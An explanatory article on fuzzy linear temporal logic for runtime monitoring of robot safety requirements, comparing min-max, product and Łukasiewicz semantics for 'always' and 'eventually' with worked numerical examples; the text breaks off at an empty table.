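# Fuzzy temporal logic for monitoring the safety of autonomous systems: degrees of truth for "always" and "eventually"

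## What do "always" and "eventually" say, and what does a degree of truth add?

Fuzzy linear temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system should behave over time and grading, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely its behaviour fits the description. It combines linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, with fuzzy logic, which goes back to Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 paper on sets without sharp boundaries. LTL has operators for "always" and "eventually", but its formulas are only ever true or false, so fuzzy logic adds the values in between. The combination appeals to people who build robots and vehicles because a requirement such as "always keep clear of people" involves time, and being "clear" of someone is a matter of degree.

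### Runs and temporal operators

An LTL formula is true or false of a run, which is the sequence of states that a system passes through. Many papers call a run a trace. For example, a delivery robot that shares a corridor with people might read its sensors at regular intervals. Each set of readings (position, speed, distance to the nearest person) is one state, and the states in order make up the run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) takes all runs to be infinite, and treats a program that stops as repeating its last state forever. At any moment, an observer has seen only a prefix, the part of the run up to now.

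Some researchers record events, such as a light turning green, instead of states. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, point out that the choice of what to record affects which requirements a run meets. In their traffic light example, a rule that red must come directly after green fails if the recorder also logs a pedestrian pressing the button between the two, even though the lights changed in the correct order.

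An atomic proposition is a basic statement about a single moment: "the robot is clear of people", "the robot is at its dock", "the battery is low". In ordinary LTL these statements are crisp, meaning that each has the value 1 (true) or 0 (false) in every state. The usual connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if–then" build larger statements out of them, and four operators bring in time. With φ and ψ standing for any formulas:

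- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds in the next state.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or in some later state, and φ holds in every state before that one.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or in some later state.
- G φ ("always", with G for "globally") holds if φ holds now and in every later state.

Next and until are the only temporal operators the logic needs, since F and G can be defined using until. F φ is the same as "true U φ", and G φ is the same as "not F not φ". For example, the robot is always clear if there is no moment, now or later, at which it is not clear. Both operators can also be evaluated one step at a time. G φ holds now exactly when φ holds now and G φ holds in the next state, and F φ holds now exactly when φ holds now or F φ holds in the next state. The fuzzy versions keep this recursion and change only the "and" and the "or" inside it.

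Most useful requirements need nested operators. "G (battery low → F docked)" means that whenever the battery runs low, the robot later reaches its dock. "G F docked" means that the robot keeps returning to the dock, while "F G docked" means that from some point on it stays there. Until (U) needs care because it requires its second condition to hold at some point. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) uses the factory rule "do not package until inspection has been completed". The formula "(not package) U inspect" is too strong for that rule if the line may shut down without inspecting or packaging anything. The weaker formula "((not package) U inspect) or G (not package)" allows for the shutdown. Researchers who mine logs of business processes use this weaker formula so often that it has a name, precedence, in their standard catalogue of patterns.

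A subscript puts a time limit on an operator. G_t φ requires φ in the present state and in each of the next t states, t + 1 states in all, and F_t φ requires φ in at least one of those states. For instance, "G_2 clear" is true if the robot is clear now and at the next two readings. Engineers often need the limit, because without it a robot could block a fire exit for a year and still meet a requirement to "eventually" move.

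Some versions of the logic are defined on finite runs. In LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which is used heavily in planning and process mining, G and F range over the states up to and including the last one. Only X needs special care, because the last state has no successor. At that state, the ordinary "next" is false and a second operator, "weak next", is true, whatever formula they are applied to.

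### Safety, liveness and the work of a monitor

How much a prefix can settle depends on the requirement, and the standard distinction is between safety and liveness. Leslie Lamport introduced it informally in 1977: a safety property requires that some bad thing does not happen, and a liveness property requires that some good thing does. Alpern and Schneider defined both precisely, treating a property as the set of infinite runs that have it. A property is a safety property if every run that lacks it has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a run that has it. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls this a bad prefix. In symbols, L is a safety property if for every run σ outside L there is a number k such that the first k states of σ, followed by any infinite sequence ρ, form a run outside L.

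"G clear" fits the definition because if the robot fails to keep clear, it does so in a particular state, and nothing later can undo the failure.

A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix of a run can be extended to a run that has the property. One example is "F docked" (the robot eventually docks). However long the robot has gone without docking, it may still dock later, so no finite observation can refute "F docked".

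Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "φ U ψ" has a safety part (φ must hold until ψ does) and a liveness part (ψ must eventually hold), and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. For example, "F_t docked" is a safety property because t + 1 states without docking are enough to establish a violation.

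The technical sense of "safety" has little to do with danger. "The robot never plays music" is a safety property, while "the gripper eventually releases the trapped hand" is a liveness property, even though a person's hand is at risk.

A monitor is a program that checks a run of a system against a specification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". It can work online, alongside the running system, or offline, on recorded logs. An online monitor has to process each new state as it arrives, without storing and rereading the whole history, and it has to use little computing time and memory because it takes both from the system it watches.

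In model checking, the best-known automatic way to verify a system before use, engineers write a model of the system and a program examines every run the model allows. A positive result therefore covers even rare runs that no test would have found, but the real machine may differ from the model, and the number of states tends to explode as the model grows. A monitor needs no model because it checks only the run that the real system is producing. Engineers can therefore attach it to a component whose inner workings they do not know, or to a machine whose surroundings they cannot describe well enough to model, as is usual for a robot among people. Monitoring also takes less computation. For nondeterministic finite automata, simple machines that often stand in for specifications, checking that every sequence one automaton can produce is accepted by another is PSPACE-complete, whereas checking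 a single sequence is NLOGSPACE-complete, so it needs very little memory.

Monitoring covers only the runs it observes, so a week of good behavior doesn't establish how the robot will behave next week. Even if the robot has kept clear so far, "G clear" remains unconfirmed, because a later violation could still refute it. Detecting a violation also doesn't prevent it. Leucker and Schallhart therefore see monitoring as a complement to model checking and testing. They consider it useful even for requirements already proved, as a second check that the proof's assumptions hold in the field.

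Their definition also allows verdicts other than yes or no. The verdict may come from any "truth domain", by which they mean an ordered set of values (a lattice) with "true" at the top and "false" at the bottom, such as the numbers from 0 to 1.

### What a crisp verdict leaves out

Monitoring "G clear" in ordinary LTL requires a threshold for when the robot counts as clear. Suppose the threshold is 1 metre, and the robot's closest approach to a person in four runs was 3 m, 1.02 m, 0.98 m and 0.1 m. The formula is true of the first two runs and false of the last two. The 1.02 m run therefore gets the same verdict as the 3 m run, and the marginal infringement at 0.98 m gets the same verdict as the near-collision at 0.1 m. The two middle runs get opposite verdicts, although they differ by only 4 cm, which is too little for many sensors to tell them apart.

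If the verdict is only used to trigger an emergency stop, some threshold is necessary and one metre may do. But an engineer comparing two versions of the control software, or checking a month of logs for signs of decline, wants the information that the verdict discards. Moving the threshold to 1.2 m does not recover that information and only changes which runs fall close to the threshold.

Fuzzy logic replaces the line with a slope. An atomic proposition receives a truth degree, a number from 0 (fully false) to 1 (fully true). For the delivery robot, let "clear" have degree 0 at 0.5 m or less from the nearest person and degree 1 at 1.5 m or more, and let it rise in a straight line between the two. With the distance d in metres, that is

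clear(d) = min(1, max(0, d − 0.5)).

Three successive readings of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.45 m then give the degrees 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The closest approaches of the four runs above give 1, 0.52, 0.48 and 0, so the two middle runs now get similar degrees, as they should.

The degree of truth distinguishes between distances only on the slope from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The robot is clear to degree 0 at both ten centimetres and half a metre, and to degree 1 at both two metres and twenty. The designer still has to choose where the slope starts and ends, just as they had to choose the 1-metre threshold, but a one-centimetre change in distance no longer switches the verdict from completely false to completely true.

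A degree of 0.8 measures how clear the robot is when the distance is known exactly, not the probability that it is clear. Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini illustrate the difference in *Fuzzy Time in Linear Temporal Logic* with an electricity grid. "There will be a power outage tomorrow" is uncertain now, but will be either true or false by tomorrow night. "The number of outages tomorrow will be low" is vague, so it may still be partly true after the outages have been counted.

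### Combining degrees: t-norms, t-conorms and negation

"Always" amounts to a long chain of "and", and "eventually" to a long chain of "or", so a temporal logic with degrees of truth needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the robot is clear to degree 0.9 at one reading and 0.8 at the next. The meaning of "and" doesn't determine how true it is that the robot was clear at both. Logicians have set conditions that any reasonable "and" should meet, and have studied the operations that meet them.

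Such an operation is a t-norm (short for triangular norm). Write x ⊗ y for the result of applying it to two degrees. Hájek (2006), in *What is mathematical fuzzy logic*, gives the standard definition, which comes down to four conditions on numbers in [0, 1]:

- x ⊗ y = y ⊗ x (commutative)
- (x ⊗ y) ⊗ z = x ⊗ (y ⊗ z) (associative)
- if y ≤ z, then x ⊗ y ≤ x ⊗ z (monotone)
- x ⊗ 1 = x (identity 1)

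A t-conorm ⊕, which represents "or", meets the first three conditions but has identity 0, so x ⊕ 0 = x. A negation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 and reverses the order, so the truer a statement is, the less true its negation is.

Associativity lets a monitor combine states one at a time, because their grouping does not affect the result. Commutativity makes the result independent of the order in which the good and bad moments came. Monotonicity guarantees that a better reading never lowers the degree of "always clear", and the identity condition guarantees that a moment of perfect clearance leaves that degree unchanged.

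Since y is at most 1, x ⊗ y is at most x ⊗ 1, which is x, and by symmetry it is also at most y. No t-norm can therefore exceed the minimum, which makes the minimum the most lenient "and". A similar argument shows that no t-conorm can fall below the maximum. On crisp inputs, the conditions give the ordinary truth table for "and", because 1 ⊗ 1 = 1 and any combination with a 0 is 0. They also give the ordinary table for "or". A fuzzy temporal logic built on these operations should therefore agree with LTL whenever all its atomic propositions are crisp. *Fuzzy Time in LTL* (Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini, 2012) proves this for its versions of always, eventually and until.

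Infinitely many operations satisfy the conditions, but most of the literature uses one of three pairs. A mathematical reason for this is that, by a result Hájek cites, every continuous t-norm is, roughly speaking, pieced together from copies of the t-norms in these three pairs.

| | Min-max | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | min(x, y) | xy | max(0, x + y − 1) |
| x or y | max(x, y) | x + y − xy | min(1, x + y) |
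| not x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 or 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1 |

Under min-max semantics, the value of an "and" is the lower of its two readings and the value of an "or" is the higher, so the other reading has no effect. Product semantics uses both readings, combining them with the formulas for the probabilities of independent events, although the readings need not be probabilities. The Łukasiewicz "and" adds up how far each reading falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1. Readings of 0.9 and 0.8 fall short by 0.1 and 0.2, so the result is 0.7. If the shortfalls total 1 or more, the result is 0.

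The three answers for "and" can differ by more than they do in the table. If the robot is at exactly one metre at both readings, it is clear to degree 0.5 each time. "Clear at both readings" then has degree 0.5 under min-max, 0.25 under product and 0 under Łukasiewicz. "Clear at one reading or the other" has degree 0.5, 0.75 and 1, respectively. The last value is counterintuitive, because the robot was only half clear at each reading, yet it is fully true that it was clear at one of them.

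According to Hájek, the computed degree of a compound statement has no definitive natural interpretation, though there are several interesting proposals, some based on question-and-answer games in which the answers may contain lies. In practice, people choose a pair by how it behaves. One consideration for a monitor is whether repeated small lapses should add up to a serious one, which happens under the other two pairs but not under min-max.

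If "not x" is defined as 1 − x, then "x or y" equals "not (not x and not y)" in all three columns of the table, as De Morgan's law requires. For the product, for example, 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy.

### Two logics called "Gödel"

The research papers use the name "Gödel" for two different systems. Frigeri and colleagues name the min-max operations, with 1 − x as negation, after Zadeh. Andreoni and colleagues call the same operations "Gödel semantics", while noting that they match standard Zadeh logic. But "Gödel logic" is also the established name for Gödel–Dummett logic, a different system that Kurt Gödel introduced in the 1930s in a proof about intuitionistic logic and Michael Dummett later axiomatised. *Gödel–Dummett linear temporal logic* (Aguilera, Diéguez and colleagues, 2023) builds a temporal logic on that system.

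In both logics, "and" is the minimum and "or" is the maximum, but "if–then" is defined differently. In the min-max logic of the table, "if x then y" means "not x, or y" and has the value max(1 − x, y). In Gödel–Dummett logic, its value is 1 whenever x ≤ y, and y otherwise. Suppose a person is near the robot to degree 0.6 and the robot is slow to degree 0.6. The rule "if a person is near, the robot is slow" then has degree 0.6 in the min-max logic and degree 1 in Gödel–Dummett logic, because the robot is slow to at least the degree that the person is near.

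*T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by part of the same group, attributes the difference between the two names to this choice of implication. The choice also changes negation, because Gödel–Dummett logic defines "not x" as "if x, then false". The resulting residual negation has the value 1 when x is 0, and 0 for every other x, however small. Suppose a robot is 0.6 m from a person, where it is clear to degree 0.1. Then "the robot is not clear" has degree 0.9 under 1 − x, but degree 0 under the residual negation. A safety alarm that waits for a high degree of "F not clear" would go off under 1 − x, but under the residual negation it would not go off until the robot was within half a metre.

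The name "product logic" is ambiguous in the same way. Frigeri and colleagues list it with the residual negation, whereas Andreoni and colleagues use a variant that defines negation as 1 − x. The name of a semantics is therefore a poor guide to how a paper defines "not" and "if–then", and it is safer to check the paper's own definitions.

### Where the fuzzy operators came from

According to Frigeri and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Thiele and Kalenka gave the classical temporal operators, including "always" and "eventually", a fuzzy interpretation in 1993 and added new operators for events a short or long time away, in the past or future. Lamine and Kabanza brought the idea to robotics in 2000, when they published FLTL, a fuzzy linear temporal logic for monitoring mobile robots, and reported experiments with it.

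FLTL has the syntax of LTL and the min-max operations. Its "always" is the unrolling rule from above with "and" read as a minimum, so the value of G φ now is the smaller of the value of φ now and the value of G φ in the next state. "Until" works the same way, with a maximum over the possible moments when its second condition is met. In their monitor, Lamine and Kabanza also weighted the evaluations at different states. They chose the weights, and how much of the history to look at, empirically for each application, so the monitor's output depended on tuning as well as on the logic.

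In 2012, Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini argued that FLTL had made the statements about each moment fuzzy but left time crisp. A single power cut, they said, reduces the truth of "there was no outage this week" to 0, and FLTL cannot express "soon" or "almost always". Their system, fuzzy-time temporal logic, adds operators for such phrases. It also leaves the choice of t-norm open, and defines G_t φ as the t-norm of the values of φ over the present state and the next t, and F_t φ as the corresponding t-conorm. Their worked examples come from smart electricity grids. Andreoni and colleagues credit the finite-run version, fuzzy LTLf, to Donadello and others in 2024. Andreoni's group used its min-max form to train neural networks on sequences of images, where a differentiable degree of truth gives the training algorithm a quantity to improve. The product and Łukasiewicz forms followed in 2026,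 also for use in machine learning.

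## How is the degree calculated over a fixed stretch of time?

With x(i) for the truth degree of a formula φ at moment i of a run, the bounded operators of Frigeri and colleagues are:

- G_t φ at moment i = x(i) ⊗ x(i+1) ⊗ … ⊗ x(i+t)
- F_t φ at moment i = x(i) ⊕ x(i+1) ⊕ … ⊕ x(i+t)

Neither line needs inner brackets, because both operations are associative. For the delivery robot's three readings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, "G_2 clear" has degree 0.8 under min-max, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684 under product, and 0.65 under Łukasiewicz. "F_2 clear" has degrees 0.95, 0.999 and 1, in the same order.

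The same values come out of the one-step recursion familiar from ordinary LTL, with the bound counting down. G_0 φ and F_0 φ are both just φ. For t ≥ 1:

- G_t φ now = (φ now) ⊗ (G_(t−1) φ at the next moment)
- F_t φ now = (φ now) ⊕ (F_(t−1) φ at the next moment)

Induction on t shows that the recursion agrees with the definition. For t = 0, both give x(i). If they agree for the bound t − 1 at every moment, then G_(t−1) φ at moment i + 1 is x(i+1) ⊗ … ⊗ x(i+t), and combining it with x(i) gives x(i) ⊗ … ⊗ x(i+t), which is the definition of G_t φ at moment i. The argument for F_t is the same with ⊕ in place of ⊗. For the robot, working backwards under product semantics gives 0.95, then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, then 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.684, as before.

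### Closed forms

Each of the three semantics has a formula that gives the degree in a single step. The shortfall of a degree x is 1 − x.

| | G_t φ | F_t φ |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | smallest value | largest value |
| Product | product of the values | 1 − product of the shortfalls |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, 1 − sum of the shortfalls) | min(1, sum of the values) |

The min-max row and the product form of G_t follow directly from the definitions. The product form of F_t follows from writing x + y − xy as 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). This shows that an "or" falls short of 1 by the product of its parts' shortfalls, so each further moment adds one more factor to that product.

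In the Łukasiewicz form of G_t, the "and" adds up the shortfalls, to a maximum of 1. The recursion applies this ceiling at every step, while the closed form applies it only once, at the end. The results are the same because shortfalls are never negative, so once the total reaches 1, later readings cannot lower it. The same reasoning, with values in place of shortfalls, gives the form for F_t. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), which describes a system for training neural networks with fuzzy logic, lists these formulas as ways to evaluate "for all" and "there exists" over n objects. It writes the Łukasiewicz "for all" as max(0, sum of the values − n + 1), which equals the closed form for G_t.

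For the same list of degrees, G_t is at least as high under min-max as under product, and at least as high under product as under Łukasiewicz. The order is reversed for F_t. For two degrees x and y, the minimum is at least as high as the product "and", xy. The product is at least as high as the Łukasiewicz "and" because the difference between xy and x + y − 1 is (1 − x)(1 − y), which is never negative. Each "and" is monotonic, so the same order holds for lists of any length.

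### The end of a finite run

Frigeri and colleagues assume an infinite run, in which moment i + t always exists. On a finite run, the recursion goes past the last moment. *Conformance Checking of Fuzzy Logs against Declarative Temporal Specifications* (Donadello, Felli and colleagues, 2024) defines a finite-run logic that gives "eventually" the value 0 beyond that moment and "always" the value 1. These are the identities of the t-conorm and the t-norm, so the missing moment doesn't change the result. "Always φ" on a finite run is then the t-norm of the degrees of φ at the remaining moments, the same as the bounded operator with t equal to the number of steps left.

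The recursion for F ("eventually") uses the ordinary next, which is 0 at the last state, and the recursion for G ("always") uses weak next, which is 1 there. If G used the ordinary next, its degree at the last state would be x ⊗ 0 = 0, and this zero would carry back through the whole run, so nothing would be "always" true to a positive degree. If F used weak next, everything would be "eventually" true to degree 1.

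If a bound reaches past the end of the run, this convention extends naturally to combining whatever degrees exist. With four states left, G_9 φ would combine four degrees instead of ten. That favours short runs on "always" requirements, since they have fewer chances to go wrong, but disadvantages them on "eventually" requirements.

### A nested formula, step by step

*Time to Reason*, by Andreoni and colleagues, includes an example that evaluates G (a → F b) under min-max semantics on a run of three moments. The formula has the same form as the earlier requirement "G (battery low → F docked)", so a can stand for "the battery is low" and b for "the robot is docked". The calculation starts with the innermost operator and works outwards.

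| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| F b | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| not a | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| a → F b | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

No moment follows moment 2, so F b there is max(0.7, 0) = 0.7. At moment 1 it is max(0.3, 0.7) and at moment 0 it is max(0.1, 0.7), both 0.7. The implication means "not a, or F b", so each entry in the last row is the larger of the two above it. "Always" takes the smallest entry in the last row, which is 0.7. That entry comes from moment 0, where the battery was low to degree 0.8 and the robot later docked only to degree 0.7.

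The other two semantics give higher results for this run, although they never give a higher result for a plain "always". Under product semantics, F b is 0.811, 0.79 and 0.7, because the partial dockings add to one another. The implications are then 0.849, 0.979 and 0.94, and their product is about 0.78. Under Łukasiewicz semantics, F b is 1 at moments 0 and 1, all three implications are 1, and so is the whole formula. Łukasiewicz semantics gives the highest result here even though its "always" is the strictest of the three, because an "eventually" inside the "always" can raise the result by more than the stricter "always" lowers it.

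Andreoni and colleagues use the example to check how their software pads runs. The software processes many runs at once and pads the shorter ones to a common length, using 0 before it applies F and 1 before it applies G. The example run still gives 0.7 when it is padded from three moments to five.

A larger example from Donadello and colleagues shows how much can hang on where a recording stops. On an assembly line, a collaborative robot holds a piece while a person applies glue, and the rule is that a quality check must follow. The degrees over six moments are:

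| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot holds | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Human glues | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Under min-max semantics, the rule G ((holds and glues) → F check) has degree 0.9. The degree would be 0.6 if the recording had stopped one moment earlier, and 0.1 if it had stopped before the check began, even though the person and the robot would have behaved the same up to that point. The convention suits runs that have really ended, but on a recording that someone cut short, it treats a duty not yet carried out as neglected.

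### Two runs that change places

The choice of semantics can also change which of two runs scores higher. Suppose a monitor takes ten readings, so t = 9. In run A, the robot is clear of people to degree 1 at nine readings and to degree 0.4 at one. On the slope used earlier, this means the robot stayed at least 1.5 m away except for one approach to 0.9 m. In run B, the degree is 0.9 at all ten readings, which corresponds to a steady distance of 1.4 m.

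| G_9 clear | Min-max | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: nine values of 1, one of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Run B: ten values of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0 |

All three semantics give run A a degree of 0.4, because its other degrees are all 1 and a degree of 1 never changes the result of a t-norm. For run B, min-max gives 0.9, product gives 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, and Łukasiewicz gives 0 because the ten shortfalls of 0.1 add up to 1. Min-max therefore ranks B well above A, while the other two rank A above B.

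The reversal depends on how long run B lasts. At a steady 0.9, the product value first drops below 0.4 at the ninth reading and the Łukasiewicz value at the seventh. Over five readings, B would score 0.59 under the product semantics and 0.5 under Łukasiewicz, and it would score higher than a run with a single lapse to 0.4 under all three semantics.

"Eventually" has the opposite problem. Suppose "docked" measures how well the robot has lined up with its charging contacts, and its degree is 0.1 at ten readings in a row. "F_9 docked" then has degree 0.1 under min-max, 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.651 under product and 1 under Łukasiewicz. A monitor using the Łukasiewicz form would report complete success for a robot that never came close to charging.

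The same arithmetic is less worrying if the formula describes a hazard. If the robot is too close to someone to degree 0.1 at each of ten readings, "F_9 too close" also has a Łukasiewicz degree of 1, which may cause a false alarm but not false reassurance. Accumulation is therefore cautious only when the formula describes something bad.

### Worst moment, compounding shortfall or spent budget

One way to choose between the semantics is by the kind of quantity a lapse uses up. Běhounek (2008), in *Modeling Costs of Program Runs in Fuzzified Propositional Dynamic Logic*, proposes reading truth degrees as costs, with 1 for something free and 0 for something unaffordable. The t-norm then determines how costs combine. He is describing computer programs, whose runs use time and memory, but the reading also applies to lapses in safety.

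The minimum corresponds to taking the largest single cost. Běhounek's example is disk space for temporary results, which a program can erase and reuse, so only the peak matters. For a robot, the degree of "always clear" is then its clearance at the worst moment. This measure is sensible when harm comes from a single event, such as a collision, and depends little on the robot's state at other times. But it doesn't reflect how often or how long the robot came close, so ten readings of 0.4 give the same result as one.

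Taking the product corresponds to adding up penalties without a limit, where a degree x has the penalty −ln x. A reading of 0.9 adds about 0.105 and a reading of 0.4 adds about 0.916. Run B's penalties therefore total 1.05 and run A's total 0.92, so B scores only slightly worse. Small shortfalls compound, but over a finite stretch the degree reaches 0 only if some reading was 0. The product therefore distinguishes a run with many small lapses from a run with one total failure, although after a few hundred small lapses the degree may be too close to 0 for the difference to matter.

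The Łukasiewicz t-norm corresponds to adding up amounts against a fixed limit. If the limit is b, an amount c has the degree 1 − c/b, and once the amounts add up to b the degree is 0. This would suit a hazard with a cumulative limit, such as a worker's exposure to noise over a shift. It suits collisions badly, because run B gets degree 0, the same as a run in which the robot hit someone, even though the robot in run B never came closer than 1.4 m.

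Běhounek's *Feasibility as a Gradual Notion* uses this accumulation. Standard logics of knowledge imply that anyone who knows the axioms also knows every theorem, however long its proof. If each step of deduction is instead feasible to a degree slightly below 1, and the "and" is the product or Łukasiewicz one, the small reductions add up and proofs become less feasible as they get longer. The minimum would not have this effect, because combining a degree with itself under the minimum leaves it unchanged.

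The Łukasiewicz budget is also tight, because it stays at 1 however many readings there are. As Andreoni and colleagues note, the result over n readings is above 0 only if their mean exceeds (n − 1)/n. For ten readings the mean must be above 0.9, and run B's is exactly 0.9, so its result is 0. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) calculates that if each of the n degrees is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of lists with a result above 0 is 1/n!. For n = 10 that is one in 3,628,800. The paper is concerned with training, where a neural network learns nothing from lists that score 0, but a monitor loses information too, because it cannot tell those lists from complete failure. Real readings are not spread evenly, though, and a robot that is fully clear most of the time may stay within the budget for a long while.

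Under both accumulating semantics, the result depends on how often the sensor reports. Suppose run B lasted one second. If the sensor took twenty readings in that second instead of ten, the product degree would fall from 0.349 to 0.122, even though the robot behaved the same way. The min-max degree would stay at 0.9. A product or Łukasiewicz degree is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling rate, and fitting a fleet with faster sensors may make every robot in it appear less safe.

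Over long stretches, the accumulating forms, product and Łukasiewicz, also make the requirement behave much like a crisp threshold just under 1.5 m. To keep "always clear" at 0.5 or above over 100 readings, a robot at a constant distance needs a degree of 0.5 at each reading under min-max (1 m), about 0.993 under product (1.493 m) and 0.995 under Łukasiewicz (1.495 m). Almost all distances on the slope from 0.5 m to 1.5 m are therefore too short under the accumulating forms. A designer who wants to use these forms over long stretches would have to make the slope for single readings much gentler.

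### Lengthening the stretch

Whatever the t-norm and t-conorm, a longer bound can only lower the degree of "always" or leave it unchanged, and can only raise the degree of "eventually" or leave it unchanged. The proof compares neighbouring bounds. Extending the bound from t to t + 1 adds one more value, y = x(i+t+1):

- G_(t+1) φ = (G_t φ) ⊗ y ≤ (G_t φ) ⊗ 1 = G_t φ
- F_(t+1) φ = (F_t φ) ⊕ y ≥ (F_t φ) ⊕ 0 = F_t φ

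Both lines use monotonicity and the identity condition, since y lies between 0 and 1. Repeating the step covers any two bounds t ≤ t′, and because G_0 φ and F_0 φ are both equal to φ, the results join into one chain:

G_t′ φ ≤ G_t φ ≤ φ ≤ F_t φ ≤ F_t′ φ.

Frigeri and colleagues prove the same facts and use them to show that the unbounded operators have a limit. (The two bounds are swapped in their printed inequality for "always", but they correctly say in the text that the values decrease.) It also follows that "always" never has a higher degree than "eventually", even when the two have different bounds.

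Product degrees over stretches of different lengths are not directly comparable. A robot that is clear to degree 0.95 at every reading has a product degree of 0.599 over ten readings and 0.358 over twenty. Ranking robots by these figures would favour those with fewer readings.

With an average, unlike a t-norm, later good readings can partly make up for a bad one. *Logic Tensor Networks* recommends generalised means for "for all" in machine learning, and the simplest of these is the ordinary mean. Run A has a mean of 0.94 despite the reading of 0.4, and an eleventh reading of 1 would raise the mean to 0.945.

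Moving the starting point of a bounded "always" can raise its degree. If a monitor re-evaluates "G_9 clear" at each moment, the reading of 0.4 drops out of the stretch after at most ten moves. The degree then returns from 0.4 to 1 if every other reading is 1.

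## What happens when there is no time limit?

"The robot always keeps clear of people" sets no time limit, and neither does "the robot eventually docks". An infinite run has no last moment from which to work backwards, so Frigeri and colleagues define the unbounded operators as limits of the bounded ones:

- G φ = the limit of G_t φ as t grows without end
- F φ = the limit of F_t φ as t grows without end

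Both limits always exist. The values G_0 φ, G_1 φ, G_2 φ, ... never rise, because including another reading in a t-norm can't increase the result, and they never fall below 0. Let L be the largest number that is at or below all of them. For any ε > 0, some value is less than L + ε, because otherwise L + ε would be a larger number at or below all of them. Every later value lies between L and that one, so the sequence converges to L. The values of F_t φ never fall and never exceed 1, so they converge by the same argument with the inequalities reversed. In *Countable Extension of Triangular Norms and Their Applications*, Hadžić, Pap and Budinčević (2002) extend every t-norm to infinite sequences in the same way, for use in a branch of geometry where the distance between two points is a probability distribution.

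The one-step recursion alone is not enough to define G φ on an infinite run. It says that G φ now equals (φ now) ⊗ (G φ at the next moment), and setting G φ to 0 at every moment satisfies this equation whatever the values of φ. On a finite run the last moment rules this solution out, but an infinite run has no last moment. If the t-norm is continuous, as all three here are, the limit is the largest solution, because unrolling the recursion t times shows that no solution can exceed G_t φ for any t. For F the limit is the smallest solution, since setting F φ to 1 at every moment also satisfies the recursion. Lamine and Kabanza's FLTL, as Frigeri and colleagues present it, has only the recursion, so strictly speaking it does not determine the value of "always".

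The closed forms still hold, with infinite sums and products in place of finite ones. Under min-max semantics, the degrees of φ over an infinite run may have no smallest value. If they are 0.6, 0.55, 0.533 and so on, approaching 0.5, then G φ is 0.5 although φ never has that degree.

### Steady readings

A robot that stays 1.49 m from the nearest person is clear to degree 0.99 at every reading. The degree of "always clear" then depends on the number of readings as follows:

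| Readings | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.904 | 0.605 | 0.366 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 1.5 m, one centimetre further away, "G clear" has degree 1 under product and Łukasiewicz semantics, as it does under min-max. With no time limit, the near-threshold that product and Łukasiewicz semantics produced over 100 readings becomes exact. If the robot stays at a constant distance, both give degree 1 at 1.5 m or more and degree 0 at any shorter distance.

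Other t-norms can do the same. As n grows, combining n copies of a degree x gives values that approach a limit L. Combining 2n copies gives the same limit, and 2n copies are two batches of n, so L ⊗ L = L if the t-norm is continuous. Such a number is called an idempotent. Under the minimum, every degree is an idempotent, so a constant run keeps its value. Under the product, only 0 and 1 satisfy L² = L, and these are also the only idempotents of the Łukasiewicz t-norm. Any continuous t-norm without idempotents strictly between 0 and 1 therefore sends every steady degree below 1 to 0.

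"Eventually" goes wrong in the opposite direction, as it did over ten readings. If "docked" has degree 0.01 at every reading, "F docked" stays at 0.01 under min-max, but it reaches 1 at the hundredth reading under Łukasiewicz and tends to 1 under product. In their electricity-grid example, Frigeri and colleagues advise against the Łukasiewicz "or" for this reason, because a long sequence of days with many outages should not count the same as a day with none. Over unlimited time, the warning applies equally to the product form, which reaches 1 whenever the values have an infinite sum, however small they are.

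### When "always" stays above zero

Under Łukasiewicz semantics, "G φ" is positive exactly when the shortfalls sum to less than 1. In the product form, it is positive exactly when every value is positive and the shortfalls have a finite sum.

The second condition comes from adding up the penalties −ln x. A reading with shortfall s has the penalty −ln(1 − s), which is at least s, so if the shortfalls have an infinite sum, the total penalty is infinite and the degree is 0. Conversely, if the shortfalls have a finite sum, only finitely many can exceed 1/2, and the penalty for each of the rest is at most 2s. The penalties for the rest therefore have a finite sum. The other penalties are also finite as long as no value is 0, so the total is finite and the degree is positive. Hadžić and colleagues give the finite sum as the test for a positive product and do not state the first condition, but it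 is necessary because a single 0 makes the whole product 0.

| Shortfalls | Their sum | Min-max | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
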